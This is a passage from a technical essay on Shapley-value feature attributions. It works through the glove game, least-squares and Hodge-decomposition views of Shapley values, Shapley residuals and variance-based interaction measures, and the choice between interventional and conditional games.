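Adding a feature to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so no contribution in this game is negative and contributions can't cancel. A feature therefore scores zero only if it never makes a set sufficient, which is true of exactly the irrelevant features. The repair does what its designers want, but it gives a set of features that yields the prediction in 99.9% of cases the same value as the empty set. Joint effects also don't show up in the scores. Gender and department each score ½, and you can't tell from this that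 neither feature guarantees the prediction alone.

A less drastic change would also remove the zeros from the admissions rule. The analyst could explain the decision instead of the number f, which the scores in the first table explain. Suppose the output is 1 for admission and 0 for rejection. The average is then ½, and learning only gender or only department leaves it there. For the rejected woman, learning both lowers it to 0, so each feature scores −¼. Across all applicants, gender and department each score +¼ for everyone admitted and −¼ for everyone rejected. Whether gender appears to matter depends on which output the analyst chose to explain.

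### Reporting the effects separately

An analyst can also keep the game and report some of the contributions that the score averages. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2020; first posted in 2019) shows how much these contributions can differ, using a model of survival on the Titanic. The model gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of surviving. When the explanation added sex, then class, then age, traveling in second class lowered his chance by 6.6 percentage points. When it added age before class, second class raised his chance by 48 points. One plausible reason is that most second-class passengers were adults, so second class lowers the prediction unless the passenger is already known to be a small child.

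Gosiewska and Biecek suggest showing how much each contribution varies over random orders. Their method, iBreakDown, combines strongly interacting features, such as age and class, into a single entry. They tested it on 5,600 explanations of models trained on 28 datasets. They report in the text that about 71% of the explanations contained interactions, but the counts in their tables add up to about 36%, which would still make interactions common enough to matter.

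*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) proposes reporting two contributions for each feature instead of the average. The standalone effect is the change in expected output when the feature is the first to become known. The in-context effect is the change when it is the last. The interaction effect is the in-context effect minus the standalone effect. For the rejected woman, gender has a standalone effect of +1 and an in-context effect of −1, so its interaction effect is −2. The method also gives each feature one of six labels, and gender would be "reversed", because its effect changes direction once the other feature is known. With two features, the Shapley value is the average of the standalone and in-context effects, so gender scores 0 even though neither effect is 0.

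The labels carry information the scores lack. In Oh's tests on four real datasets, between 45% and 57% of pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels. The labels also distinguish cases that have the same pairwise interaction value, such as one feature making another redundant and one feature switching another off. On fitted models, the method identified how a feature interacted in 86% to 88% of cases. It was no better than existing methods at detecting interactions, and Oh found that applying similar rules to Shapley interaction values worked about as well.

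With more than two features, a feature's effects when it joins first and last don't show its effects in between. The switch in Huang and Marques-Silva's first classifier changes nothing when it joins first or last, so Oh's rules would label it "inactive". Its contributions of −¼ and +¼ arise only when exactly one other feature is known. Oh also reports the average absolute value of the interaction over individual background inputs. This is ¼ for the switch, so a user who checked it as well as the label would see that the switch affects the output.

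## The glove game: Shapley values as a projection

In the glove game, a standard example in game theory, player 1 owns a left-hand glove and players 2 and 3 each own a right-hand glove. A pair sells for 1, and an unpaired glove is worth nothing. A coalition is therefore worth 1 if it contains player 1 and at least one other player, and 0 otherwise. The same game arises from a machine learning model that outputs 1 when x1 and at least one of x2 and x3 equal 1, and 0 otherwise, if the analyst explains its output at the input (1, 1, 1) and sets unknown features to 0.

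Player 1 contributes 0 in the two orders where it joins first and 1 in the other four, so its Shapley value is 4/6, or 2/3. Players 2 and 3 split the remaining 1/3 equally, so each gets 1/6.

A projection gives the same scores. It replaces something complicated with the closest member of a simpler class and discards the difference. Kumar and colleagues trace this view of Shapley values to Kleinberg and Weiss's work in the 1980s. An analyst can project either the coalitions' worths or the players' marginal contributions. Both projections give 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, but they discard different things.

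### Fitting an additive game to the worths

Suppose an analyst approximates the worth of every coalition by a constant c plus a number b_i for each member i. Least squares picks the numbers that

minimize Σ w(S) · (v(S) − c − Σ b_i)²

where the outer sum runs over all coalitions S, the inner sum over the members of S, and w(S) is the weight on coalition S. The answer depends on the weights.

With equal weights, the glove game gives b = (3/4, 1/4, 1/4) and c = −1/4. These b's are the Banzhaf values, the plain averages of each player's marginal contributions. Player 1, for example, contributes 0 to the empty coalition and 1 to each of the other three. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, credit Hammer and Holzman with showing that equal weights always produce Banzhaf values. This holds only if the constant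 is free. Forcing c to be 0 changes b to (5/8, 1/8, 1/8).

To get Shapley values, the analyst fixes the fit at both ends, so that it is exact for the empty coalition and for the full one. The problem becomes

minimize Σ μ(S) · (v(S) − Σ b_i)², subject to b_1 + … + b_n = v(N)

where v(∅) = 0 and the outer sum leaves out ∅ and N. The KernelSHAP weights are

μ(S) = (n − 1) / (C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|))

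and C(n, k) is the number of coalitions of size k. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, note that this formula gives infinite weight to ∅ and N, which has the same effect as fixing the two ends.

The result is much older than SHAP. Faigle and Grabisch (2016), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, credit Charnes and colleagues, who in 1988 solved the problem for any positive weights that depend only on coalition size and found the Shapley value as a special case. (Faigle and Grabisch print the special weights upside down, as C(n − 2, |S| − 1) instead of its reciprocal. This makes no difference with three players, but it does with four.)

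The table compares the two fits. Each miss is the true worth minus the fitted one.

| Coalition | Worth | Banzhaf fit | Miss | Shapley fit | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| {2} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
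| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The largest miss in the Shapley fit is at {1}. If the scores are read as an additive game, a left glove is worth 2/3 by itself, but in the glove game it is worth nothing without a right glove. The misses in the last column are the null-space part of the glove game.

The squared errors add up to 1/2 for the Banzhaf fit and 2/3 for the Shapley fit. The Shapley fit is worse by this measure because it has to be exact for the group with no players and the group with all of them. That constraint makes the Shapley values add up to 1, the price of the pair, while the Banzhaf values add up to 5/4.

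The Fourier terms from the admissions example show why the two sets of scores differ. With equal weights, the best fit keeps only the constant and first-order terms. The Shapley formula also divides higher-order odd terms among the players. The glove game has one such term, of third order with coefficient 1/8, and each player's share of it is −2 · (1/8) / 3 = −1/12. Subtracting 1/12 from the equal-weight scores of 3/4 and 1/4 gives the Shapley values of 2/3 and 1/6.

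### What the weights do

With three players, μ(S) is 1/3 for all six coalitions other than the empty and full ones, so the Shapley fit differs from the Banzhaf fit only in having to match the game exactly at those two. With four or more players, the weights matter too. Suppose a third owner of a right-hand glove joins the game. The KernelSHAP weights are now 1/4 for coalitions of one or three players and 1/8 for pairs, and player 1 scores 3/4. If the fit still has to be exact at the empty and full coalitions but all the others are weighted equally, player 1 scores 13/16. With ten players, a coalition of one gets 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

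Covert and Lee solve the fixed-total problem in two steps. They first fit the scores without constraining their sum, then correct them to give the right total. In the three-player glove game, the first step gives (3/5, 1/10, 1/10), which falls short of 1 by 1/5. The weights treat all players alike, so the correction adds 1/15 to each score, giving 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

KernelSHAP solves the same problem on a sample of coalitions, drawn with probabilities proportional to μ(S). It was unclear whether its estimates were biased, so Covert and Lee derived an unbiased version and ran both 250 times on a prediction from census income data. Nearly all of the error in both was random variation. The original had almost no bias and varied much less than the unbiased version, so they recommend keeping it.

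Being a best fit only weakly justifies the scores, because many other rules are also best fits. Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo described a whole family of "least-square values" in 1998, which solve the fixed-total problem with other weights, and *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms* (2025) is a recent attempt to characterize the family by axioms. Faigle and Grabisch prove that every linear rule for scoring players solves some least-squares problem. Their proof in this direction takes one line, since any rule's scores are trivially the closest scores to themselves. The case for Shapley values therefore has to rest on the particular weights and the fixed total, or on the axioms.

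The fit is more useful as a description of what SHAP does. In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) treat each SHAP explanation as an additive model fitted at a single input, which leads to a practical check. The analyst trains a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, on the same data as the black box. If it matches the black box's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, they conclude that SHAP can generally be trusted on that dataset. They found a large gap between the two models on a bird photo classification task.

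In this check, matching accuracy is weaker evidence than reproducing the predictions, because two equally accurate models can disagree about individual inputs. But reproducing the predictions isn't conclusive either. Enouen and Liu use the conditional game, and their theorems imply that when features are correlated, even a model without interactions can have a non-additive conditional game.

### Fitting a game to each player's contributions

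Stern and Tettenhorst project marginal contributions instead of worths. The gradient of a game v labels each edge of the cube with its marginal contribution:

∇v(S, S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

Player i's partial gradient, ∇_i v, keeps these numbers on the edges where i joins and is 0 on all others. In the glove game, player 1's partial gradient is 1 on the edges where player 1 joins {2}, {3} or {2, 3}, and 0 on the other nine. The players' partial gradients add up to the full gradient.

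A player's partial gradient is usually not the gradient of any game. If it were, that game would give the player's part of the worth of every coalition, instead of only a share of the final total. Along any path from one corner to another, the gradient of a game u adds up to the difference in u between the two corners. But from the empty coalition to {1, 2}, player 1's partial gradient adds up to 0 through {1} and to 1 through {2}, so it can't be the gradient of a game.

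Stern and Tettenhorst prove that all the partial gradients are gradients of games only if v is additive. In an additive game, player i's part of v(S) is v({i}) if i belongs to S and 0 otherwise. For other games they settle for the closest approximation. The component game v_i is the game u with u(∅) = 0 that minimizes

Σ (∇u − ∇_i v)², summed over all edges of the cube

For the glove game, the components are:

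| Coalition | v | v_1 | v_2 | v_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 0 | 5/12 | −5/24 | −5/24 |
| {2} | 0 | −5/24 | 1/6 | 1/24 |
| {3} | 0 | −5/24 | 1/24 | 1/6 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 5/8 | 0 | 3/8 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | −1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The last row contains the Shapley values. Stern and Tettenhorst prove that this always happens by checking Shapley's four axioms. The partial gradients add up to ∇v. The projection doesn't change ∇v, which is already a gradient, so the components add up to v, which gives efficiency. A null player's partial gradient is 0 everywhere, and so is that player's component. Swapping two players relabels the cube without changing any distances, which gives symmetry. Linearity holds because every step is linear. Only the Shapley values satisfy all four axioms, so the entries in the last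 row must be the Shapley values.

In practice the analyst can find the components without constructing the projection. At the minimum, the parts of ∇_i v that the fit leaves over must balance at every corner, with as much flowing in as flowing out. Otherwise, raising or lowering u at that corner would improve the fit. Writing out this balance gives one equation per coalition:

n · v_i(S) − (sum of v_i over the n neighbors of S) = v(S) − v(S′)

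Here S′ is the neighbor of S reached by adding i, or by removing i if S already contains it. The operation on the left is called the graph Laplacian of the cube. Together with v_i(∅) = 0, the equations have exactly one solution. For player 1 at the coalition {2}, the left side is 3 · (−5/24) − (0 + 5/8 − 1/4) = −1, and the right side is v({2}) − v({1, 2}) = −1.

The split of ∇_i v into a gradient and a balanced remainder is a Hodge decomposition. Kumar and colleagues call the remainder player i's Shapley residual. At the empty coalition, for example, player 1's residual is −5/12 on the edge to {1} and 5/24 on each of the other two edges, and these three values sum to 0.

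Stern and Tettenhorst also solve the equations explicitly, which shows how the Shapley weights arise. Write a(T) for player i's contribution to a coalition T of the other players. With three players, define

h(S) = (7·a(S) + 2·(sum of a over coalitions one step from S) + a(the coalition two steps from S)) / 24

where S and the coalitions near it all exclude i. Then v_i(S ∪ {i}) = h(∅) + h(S) and v_i(S) = h(∅) − h(S). For the full coalition, S contains both of the other players. The contribution to the empty coalition gets a weight of 7/24 from h(∅) and 1/24 from h(S), or 1/3 in all. The contributions to coalitions of one get 2/24 + 2/24 = 1/6 each, and the contribution to the coalition of two gets 1/3. These are the weights in Shapley's formula.

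### Reading the other rows

The rest of the table is harder to interpret. The row for {1} divides a worth of 0 into 5/12 for player 1 and −5/24 each for players 2 and 3, who are not in the coalition.

Lim (2021), in *A Hodge Theoretic Extension of Shapley Axioms*, interprets v_i(S) using a random walk that starts at the empty coalition. At each step, a player chosen uniformly at random joins the coalition, or leaves if already in it. Player i is credited with the change in worth each time i joins or leaves. Lim proves that v_i(S) is player i's average total credit when the walk first reaches S. Players 2 and 3 can have nonzero parts in {1} because they may have joined and left before the walk reached {1}.

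Lim also gives five axioms that only the component games satisfy. Efficiency, symmetry and linearity apply to every coalition instead of only the full one. Under a stronger null-player axiom, removing a null player from the game doesn't affect anyone else's component. The fifth axiom, reflection, requires v_i(S) + v_i(S ∪ {i}) to be the same for every S that excludes i. For player 1 in the glove game, this sum is always 5/12.

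Lim defends reflection by pairing each path of the walk with a mirror image in which player i's joins and departures are swapped, so i's credits change sign. This is a good reason if coalitions can shrink as well as grow. In Shapley's joining orders they only grow, so someone who accepts Shapley's reasoning could still reject reflection, along with Lim's reading of the rows above the last one. Lim's *Axiomatic and Probabilistic Foundations for the Hodge-Theoretic Shapley Value*, an October 2025 revision of the same paper, lists an "independency principle" among its five axioms and keeps the random walk.

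### More than one discarded part

For the fit to the worths, Shapley values discard what is nearly a single, well-defined part of the game. The scores determine the additive game and therefore its error at each coalition. An analyst who wants to summarize these errors in one number still has to choose how to weight the coalitions.

Stern and Tettenhorst show that the analyst can also give each edge its own weight when minimizing the squared differences. If the weight depends only on the size of the coalition that the player joins, the four axioms still hold and the last row still contains the Shapley values, but the other rows change. For example, with a weight of |S| + 1 on the edge from S to S ∪ {i}, player 1's component rises from 5/12 to 16/31 at {1} and from 5/8 to 20/31 at {1, 2}. This version violates reflection, because player 1's sum is 16/31 for the pair ∅ and {1} but 12/31 for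 the pair {2} and {1, 2}.

The remainders change with the components. The next table shows player 1's remainder on the edges where player 1 joins, for three sets of weights. The last set comes from Shapley's formula, which gives an edge a weight of 1/3 if the player joins first or last and 1/6 if the player joins second.

| Player 1 joins | Contribution | Equal weights | Weights of 1, 2 and 3 by size | Shapley weights |
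|---|---|---|---|---|
| the empty coalition | 0 | −0.42 | −0.52 | −0.31 |
| {2} or {3} | 1 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| {2, 3} | 1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

All three columns belong to the same game and the same scores, so the size of a residual also depends on the choice of edge weights. But the weights don't affect whether there is a residual. The fit is exact for any positive weights if a player's partial gradient is the gradient of a game, and for no weights otherwise.

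Weights that treat players differently also change the scores. Halving the weight on the edge from the empty coalition to {1} raises player 1's score to 13/17 and lowers the others to 2/17 each. Stern and Tettenhorst interpret this as player 1 being reluctant to go first. If player 1 refuses to go first, the coalition {1} disappears from the cube, along with the only edges on which players 2 and 3 contribute anything, so player 1 receives the whole price of the pair.

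Kumar and colleagues weight every edge equally when they define their residuals. This is the natural default, and Lim's axioms support it, but it doesn't match the average that defines the scores. As Faigle and Grabisch explain, the Shapley value treats all coalition sizes as equally likely. Equal edge weights, like the Banzhaf value, treat all coalitions as equally likely, and most coalitions are mid-sized. With ten features, each feature has 512 edges, and on 252 of them it joins a coalition of four or five others. These edges carry 49% of the weight in the fit but only 20% in the Shapley average. The two edges where the feature joins first or last carry 0.4% in the fit and 20% in the average.

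Suppose one of the ten features contributes 0 to the empty coalition and 1 to every other coalition. That single zero lowers the feature's Shapley value from 1 to 0.9, but in the equally weighted fit it is only one of the feature's 512 edges.

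## Shapley residuals: a measure of loss for each feature

The Shapley residual is the part of a feature's contributions that its component game can't reproduce. Kumar, Scheidegger, Venkatasubramanian and Friedler proposed attaching it to the feature's score as a warning. They presented a first version at a workshop in 2020 and the full paper in 2021. In their interpretation, a large residual means the score reflects more than the feature acting by itself, and a small one means most of the effect is the feature's own.

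The residual of feature i is

r_i = ∇_i v − ∇v_i

where ∇_i v holds the feature's marginal contributions and ∇v_i is the gradient of its component game. The residual has one entry for every edge of the cube, which is 5,120 entries with ten features. In their experiments Kumar and colleagues therefore report a single number, the scaled residual. This is the length of r_i (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by the length of ∇_i v. For a null player both lengths are zero and the ratio is undefined.

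### Computing a residual

The algorithm produces the Shapley value and the residual together:

1. Compute the worth of all 2^n coalitions.
2. Write feature i's contribution on each edge where i joins, and 0 on every other edge. This gives ∇_i v.
3. Find, by least squares, the game v_i whose changes along the edges come closest to ∇_i v.
4. Subtract those changes from ∇_i v. What remains is the residual.
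5. Take v_i(N) − v_i(∅), which is the Shapley value.

For x2 in f2 = x1 + 2·x2·x3, the fit in step 3 gives a game worth ½ when only x2 is known, −½ when only x3 is known and 1 when both are. Learning x1 doesn't change these values, so it is enough to list the edges where x1 is unknown:

| Edge | Contribution of x2 | Change in the component game | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 joins the empty coalition | 0 | ½ | −½ |
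| x2 joins {x3} | 2 | 1½ | ½ |
| x3 joins the empty coalition | 0 | −½ | ½ |
| x3 joins {x2} | 0 | ½ | −½ |

The contributions have length 2 and the residual has length 1, so the scaled residual is 0.5. (On the full cube every row appears twice, which multiplies both lengths by √2.) Half of the residual's entries lie on edges where x3 joins. The component game's value changes there even though x2 isn't joining, because a game's value can't rise by different amounts along the two x2 edges without also changing along the x3 edges.

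### When a residual is zero

A feature's residual is zero exactly when the feature contributes the same amount to every coalition. All n residuals are therefore zero exactly when the game is additive.

Kumar and colleagues define the residual of a set S of features as the entry-by-entry sum of its members' residuals. This sum is zero when the members of S don't interact with features outside S, however much they interact with one another. In f2, x1 has a residual of zero. The residuals of x2 and x3 are nonzero but exact negatives of each other, so the set {x2, x3} also has a residual of zero. From these residuals, an analyst can work out that x1 acts alone and that x2 and x3 interact only with each other.

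The residuals of all the features always sum to zero, because the partial gradients add up to ∇v and so do the gradients of the component games. A set and its complement therefore have residuals of equal length. With three features, the residuals of pairs give no information beyond those of single features.

The condition that the paper gives for a set not to interact with the rest is too weak. It requires v(C) = v(S) + v(C \ S) for every coalition C that contains all of S, where C \ S is the part of C outside S. The glove game meets this condition for S = {1, 2}: those two players already own a pair of gloves, and player 3 adds nothing to them. But player 3 does add 1 to player 1 alone, and the residual of {1, 2} is not zero. The condition that matches a zero residual is

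v(C) = v(C ∩ S) + v(C \ S), for every coalition C

which also covers coalitions that contain only part of S. For a single feature the two conditions are the same, so the error doesn't affect the scaled residuals in the paper's experiments.

Zero residuals can also follow from the form of the model. Suppose that f(x) = g(x_S) + h(x_rest), where x_S contains the features in S and x_rest contains the others. In the interventional game, a coalition's worth is then the average of g with the coalition's members in S known, plus the average of h with its other members known. Neither average depends on which features in the other group are known, so S has a residual of zero. In the conditional game, this result also requires the features in S to be independent of the rest.

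The reverse does not hold, because a game describes the model at one input. With independent inputs, the product 2·x2·x3 has the interaction term

2 · (x2 − average of x2) · (x3 − average of x3)

If x3 equals its average at the explained input, this term and all the residuals are zero, even though the model multiplies the two features.

### A formula for the scaled residual

Kumar and colleagues compute residuals numerically. The Fourier terms introduced with the admissions rule also give a formula for the residuals, which shows what the scaled residual measures.

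Take a Fourier term χ_T of order k. Of the n neighbors of a coalition S, k differ from it in a member of T and have the value −χ_T(S), and the other n − k have the value χ_T(S). The graph Laplacian, which takes n times the value at S and subtracts the neighbors' values, gives

n·χ_T(S) − (n − k)·χ_T(S) + k·χ_T(S) = 2k·χ_T(S)

χ_T is an eigenvector of the Laplacian with eigenvalue 2k. The other side of Stern and Tettenhorst's equation is v(S) minus the worth of the coalition that differs from S only in feature i. For χ_T, this equals 2·χ_T(S) if i belongs to T and 0 if it doesn't. Since 2/(2k) = 1/k, the component game v_i contains each Fourier term of v that involves i, with its coefficient β_T divided by k. Each term is therefore divided equally among the features in T, just as the Shapley value divides each interaction term equally among its features.

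The lengths follow. A term with coefficient c changes by 2c in size along every edge in the direction of one of its k members, and there are k·2^(n−1) such edges. The squared length of its gradient is therefore 2^(n+1)·k·c². Gradients of different Fourier terms are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add:

squared length of ∇v_i = 2^(n+1) · Σ β_T² / |T|

squared length of ∇_i v = 2^(n+1) · Σ β_T²

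Both sums run over the coalitions T that contain i. The second has no division by |T| because ∇_i v keeps only the edges in direction i. The residual is perpendicular to ∇v_i, as the remainder of a least-squares fit always is, so by Pythagoras its squared length is the difference between the two. Dividing by the squared length of ∇_i v gives

(scaled residual)² = 1 − (Σ β_T² / |T|) / (Σ β_T²)

The residual is 1 minus the average of 1/k over the Fourier terms that contain the feature, where k is a term's order and each term is weighted by its squared coefficient. A first-order term adds nothing to the residual, a second-order term adds half its squared coefficient, a third-order term adds two thirds, and so on.

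| Game | Feature | Squared coefficients of orders 1, 2 and 3 | Squared scaled residual | Scaled residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + 2·x2·x3 | x1 | 1/4, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 + 2·x2·x3 | x2 or x3 | 1/4, 1/4, 0 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Admissions rule | gender or department | 0, 1/4, none | 1/2 | 0.71 |
| Glove game | player 1 | 9/64, 2/64, 1/64 | 5/36 | 0.37 |
| Glove game | player 2 or 3 | 1/64, 2/64, 1/64 | 5/12 | 0.65 |

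The second row agrees with the worked example. The glove game's component table is another check. In that table, player 1's residual has a squared length of 5/12 and the contributions have a squared length of 3, so the ratio is again 5/36.

Since no term has an order above n, the squared scaled residual can't exceed 1 − 1/n. The largest possible scaled residual is therefore 0.71 with two features, 0.82 with three and 0.95 with ten. Kumar and colleagues scale residuals to make them easier to compare across experiments, but 0.71 is the maximum in the two-feature admissions game and well below the maximum in a game with ten features. Any pure two-way term gives 0.71, whatever the number of features.

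Even-order terms count toward the residual, although they don't affect the scores. This is why the rejected woman's gender can have a score of 0 and the highest scaled residual that a two-feature game allows. An estimator that ignores the even part of the game, such as Fumagalli and colleagues' OddSHAP, therefore can't supply residuals as a by-product.

When a feature interacts with only one other feature, and contributes a without it and b with it, the formula becomes

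scaled residual = |b − a| / (2·√(a² + b²))

Contributions of 1 and 2 give a scaled residual of 0.22. If one of the two contributions is zero, the scaled residual is 0.5, whatever the size of the other. For example, at the input (1, 0.01, 0.01), x2 in f2 contributes at most 0.0002 to the output but still has a scaled residual of 0.5, so users also need to see the contributions in the units of the model's output.

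### The variance over joining orders

A simpler way to measure whether a feature's contributions are constant is to compute their variance over all joining orders:

σ_i² = average of (contribution of i − φ_i)²

Every coalition that excludes i is the set of features before i in some order, so the variance is zero exactly when the residual is zero. Dividing the standard deviation σ_i by the root mean square of the contributions gives a relative measure that ranges from 0 to 1 for any number of features. The last row of the table below shows the ten-feature case from the discussion of edge weights, where a feature contributes 0 to the empty coalition and 1 to every other coalition.

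| Feature | Shapley value | Scaled residual | Standard deviation | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 in x1 + 2·x2·x3 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Gender in the admissions rule | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 1 in the glove game | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Player 2 in the glove game | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| The ten-feature case | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The two measures are closely related. If all coalitions counted equally, the squared relative standard deviation would be the share of Σ β_T² that comes from terms of order two or more. The squared scaled residual is the same share with each of those terms multiplied by 1 − 1/k, where k is the term's order. This factor is between ½ and 1, so the squared scaled residual is always between half of that share and the whole of it.

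The more important difference is that the variance uses the same weights as the Shapley value, while the residual weights all edges equally. In the ten-feature case, the feature contributes nothing on its own. The standard deviation of 0.3 reflects this, but the scaled residual of 0.04 barely does. A user who took 0.04 as reassurance would wrongly expect the feature to be worth about 0.9 by itself. I can see no reason to weight a warning about an average differently from the average itself.

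The variance is also cheap to estimate. Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, shows that two methods climate scientists use to divide a simulated change among its causes both compute Shapley values, and then estimates them from randomly drawn joining orders. One order gives a contribution for every factor. From M orders, the analyst gets the estimated score, which is the average contribution, and the sample variance

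s_i² = Σ (contribution in order m − estimated score)² / (M − 1)

without running the model again. M orders require at most 2 + M·(n − 1) runs. In Jansma's example, a simple climate model with 14 factors, that is at most 1,302 runs for 100 orders, against 16,384 for all coalitions. Jansma uses s_i to compute the standard error of the score, s_i/√M. The standard error shrinks toward zero as M grows, while s_i itself settles at σ_i, so only s_i can serve as a measure of interaction. KernelSHAP users don't get it for free, because KernelSHAP samples coalitions instead of orders.

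Analysts who pair each order with its reverse have to compute the variance over the individual orders. Mayer and Wüthrich's result in *Shapley Values* implies that, in a game with no interactions among more than two features, a feature's contributions in each such pair average to its exact score, so the pair averages have zero variance however strong the interactions are. In the admissions game, for example, gender's only pair average is 0.

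Arthur, a company that sells software for monitoring AI models, published a tutorial with code for computing residuals. The tutorial describes the residual as a measure of how much a player's edges deviate from a constant, which is closer to defining the standard deviation. In its example, Reid adds 1 point to a trivia team's score unless Max is there to argue with him, and a third player always adds 9. Reid's Shapley value is 0.5 and Max's is −0.5. Both have a scaled residual of 0.5, and the third player's is 0.

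### Partners, signs and purposes

The length of a residual doesn't identify the feature's partners, but the full vectors do. Multiplying the residuals of i and j entry by entry and adding the products gives, by the same algebra as before,

r_i · r_j = −2^(n+1) · Σ β_T² / |T|, summed over the coalitions T that contain both i and j

The terms in the sum all have the same sign, so they can't cancel. The result is zero only if i and j share no Fourier term, meaning neither affects the other's contributions. In the glove game it is −5/24 for every pair of players, including the two owners of right-hand gloves, who interact because a second right-hand glove adds no value.

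With sampled orders, the covariance between two features' contributions is a rougher guide to whether they interact. Mayer and Wüthrich point out that contributions from features in separate additive groups are uncorrelated. In f2, the contributions of x2 and x3 always add up to 2, so their correlation is −1. But the covariance can also be zero for features that interact. For instance, it is zero for x1 and x2 if they share an interaction term of 1, each shares a term of 3 with x3, and there is no three-way term.

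Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, cite the residual as the measure of how far a model violates additivity, but judge that it requires too much computation for language models. They instead score pairs of tokens by comparing the model's output with both tokens present, with each one removed and with both removed. This takes four runs per pair and shows which tokens interact, but it tests each pair only with all the other tokens present.

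Nor does the length show whether features reinforce or replace each other. The family of models with the scores (1, 1, 1) included these two:

x1 + 2·x2·x3

x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 − 2·x2·x3

In the first model, x2 contributes 0 without x3 and 2 with it, while in the second these contributions are reversed. The two models have identical scores, scaled residuals and variances, even though raising x2 changes only the first model's output. To distinguish the models, a user needs the individual contributions, or at least the sign of the interaction term.

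Kumar and colleagues also write that if a model splits additively for some feature, a practitioner understands what to expect when that feature changes. The model f3 = x1 + x2 + x3 + 1 − x2² is a counterexample. All its residuals are zero, but a small increase in x2 lowers the output even though x2 has a score of 1. A large residual is also not a reason to reject the scores if the user only wants to divide a total.

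## A linear model with correlated inputs: residuals without interactions in the model

A feature can have a large residual even if the model never combines it with another feature. Kumar and colleagues show this with a linear model:

f(x1, x2) = x1 + 3·x2

Both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is a. The input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 4. In the interventional game, x1 is worth 1, x2 is worth 3 and the pair is worth 4. This game is additive, so the scores equal the model's coefficients and both residuals are zero for any a.

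In the conditional game, learning that x1 = 1 also changes the expected value of x2 from 0 to a. This makes x1 alone worth 1 + 3a and, by the same reasoning, x2 alone worth 3 + a. The pair is still worth 4, so the interaction term is

4 − (1 + 3a) − (3 + a) = −4a

Each feature receives half of this term, which gives scores of 1 + a and 3 − a. Each residual has length 2|a|.

| Correlation | Interaction term | Scores | x1 joins first, second | x2 joins first, second | Scaled residuals |
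|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 1.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 0.5 | 3.5, 1.5 | 0.39, 0.26 |
| 1 | −4 | 2, 2 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 0.5, 3.5 | −0.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 4.5 | 0.63, 0.19 |

At a correlation of 1, the two features carry the same information, so whichever joins first accounts for the whole output and the other adds nothing. The scaled residual is 0.5, the same as for x2 in x1 + 2·x2·x3, a model that does multiply two features. A negative correlation can produce a larger scaled residual. At −0.5, x2 is likely to be low when x1 = 1, so x1 lowers the expected output if it joins first and raises it if it joins second. Its scaled residual is 0.63, close to the two-feature maximum of 0.71.

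### What each version detects

Kumar and colleagues conclude that interventional residuals detect interactions in the model and conditional residuals detect interactions in the data. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, repeat this interpretation. It works for additive models, but in other models the two sources can cancel. Consider

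f(x1, x2) = x1 + 3·x2 + 4·x1·x2

with a correlation of 0.5. At (1, 1), the conditional game is worth 2 with no features known, 4.5 with x1, 5.5 with x2 and 8 with both. Each feature contributes the same amount whether it joins first or second, so both conditional residuals are zero despite the product. In the interventional game the four worths are 2, 1, 3 and 8. The interaction term is 6, and the scaled residuals are 0.59 and 0.42.

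A conditional residual of zero doesn't show that the inputs are independent either. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, give a general formula for the interaction term of a linear model with two normal inputs. For x1 + 3·x2 it reduces to

−a·(3·x1 + x2)

which is zero at the input (1, −3) for every correlation.

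The same paper tests a model with four equally correlated features, one of which the model ignores. At a correlation of 0.9, all four features, including the ignored one, had equally large effects in the conditional game when they joined first. Their effects were small when they joined last, because the other three already carried most of the information.

The conditional residual alone doesn't show whether correlation is responsible or whether the model isn't additive. Computing the interventional residual as well can separate some of these cases. If the interventional residuals are zero and the conditional ones are not, the correlation is responsible. A nonzero interventional residual means the model isn't additive.

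### The dispute over which game to use

Sarpong and Commey summarize a disagreement about which game should define the scores. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended the interventional game for almost all uses because using the conditional game confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the conditional game for risk management because the interventional game runs the model on inputs that never occur and can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores.

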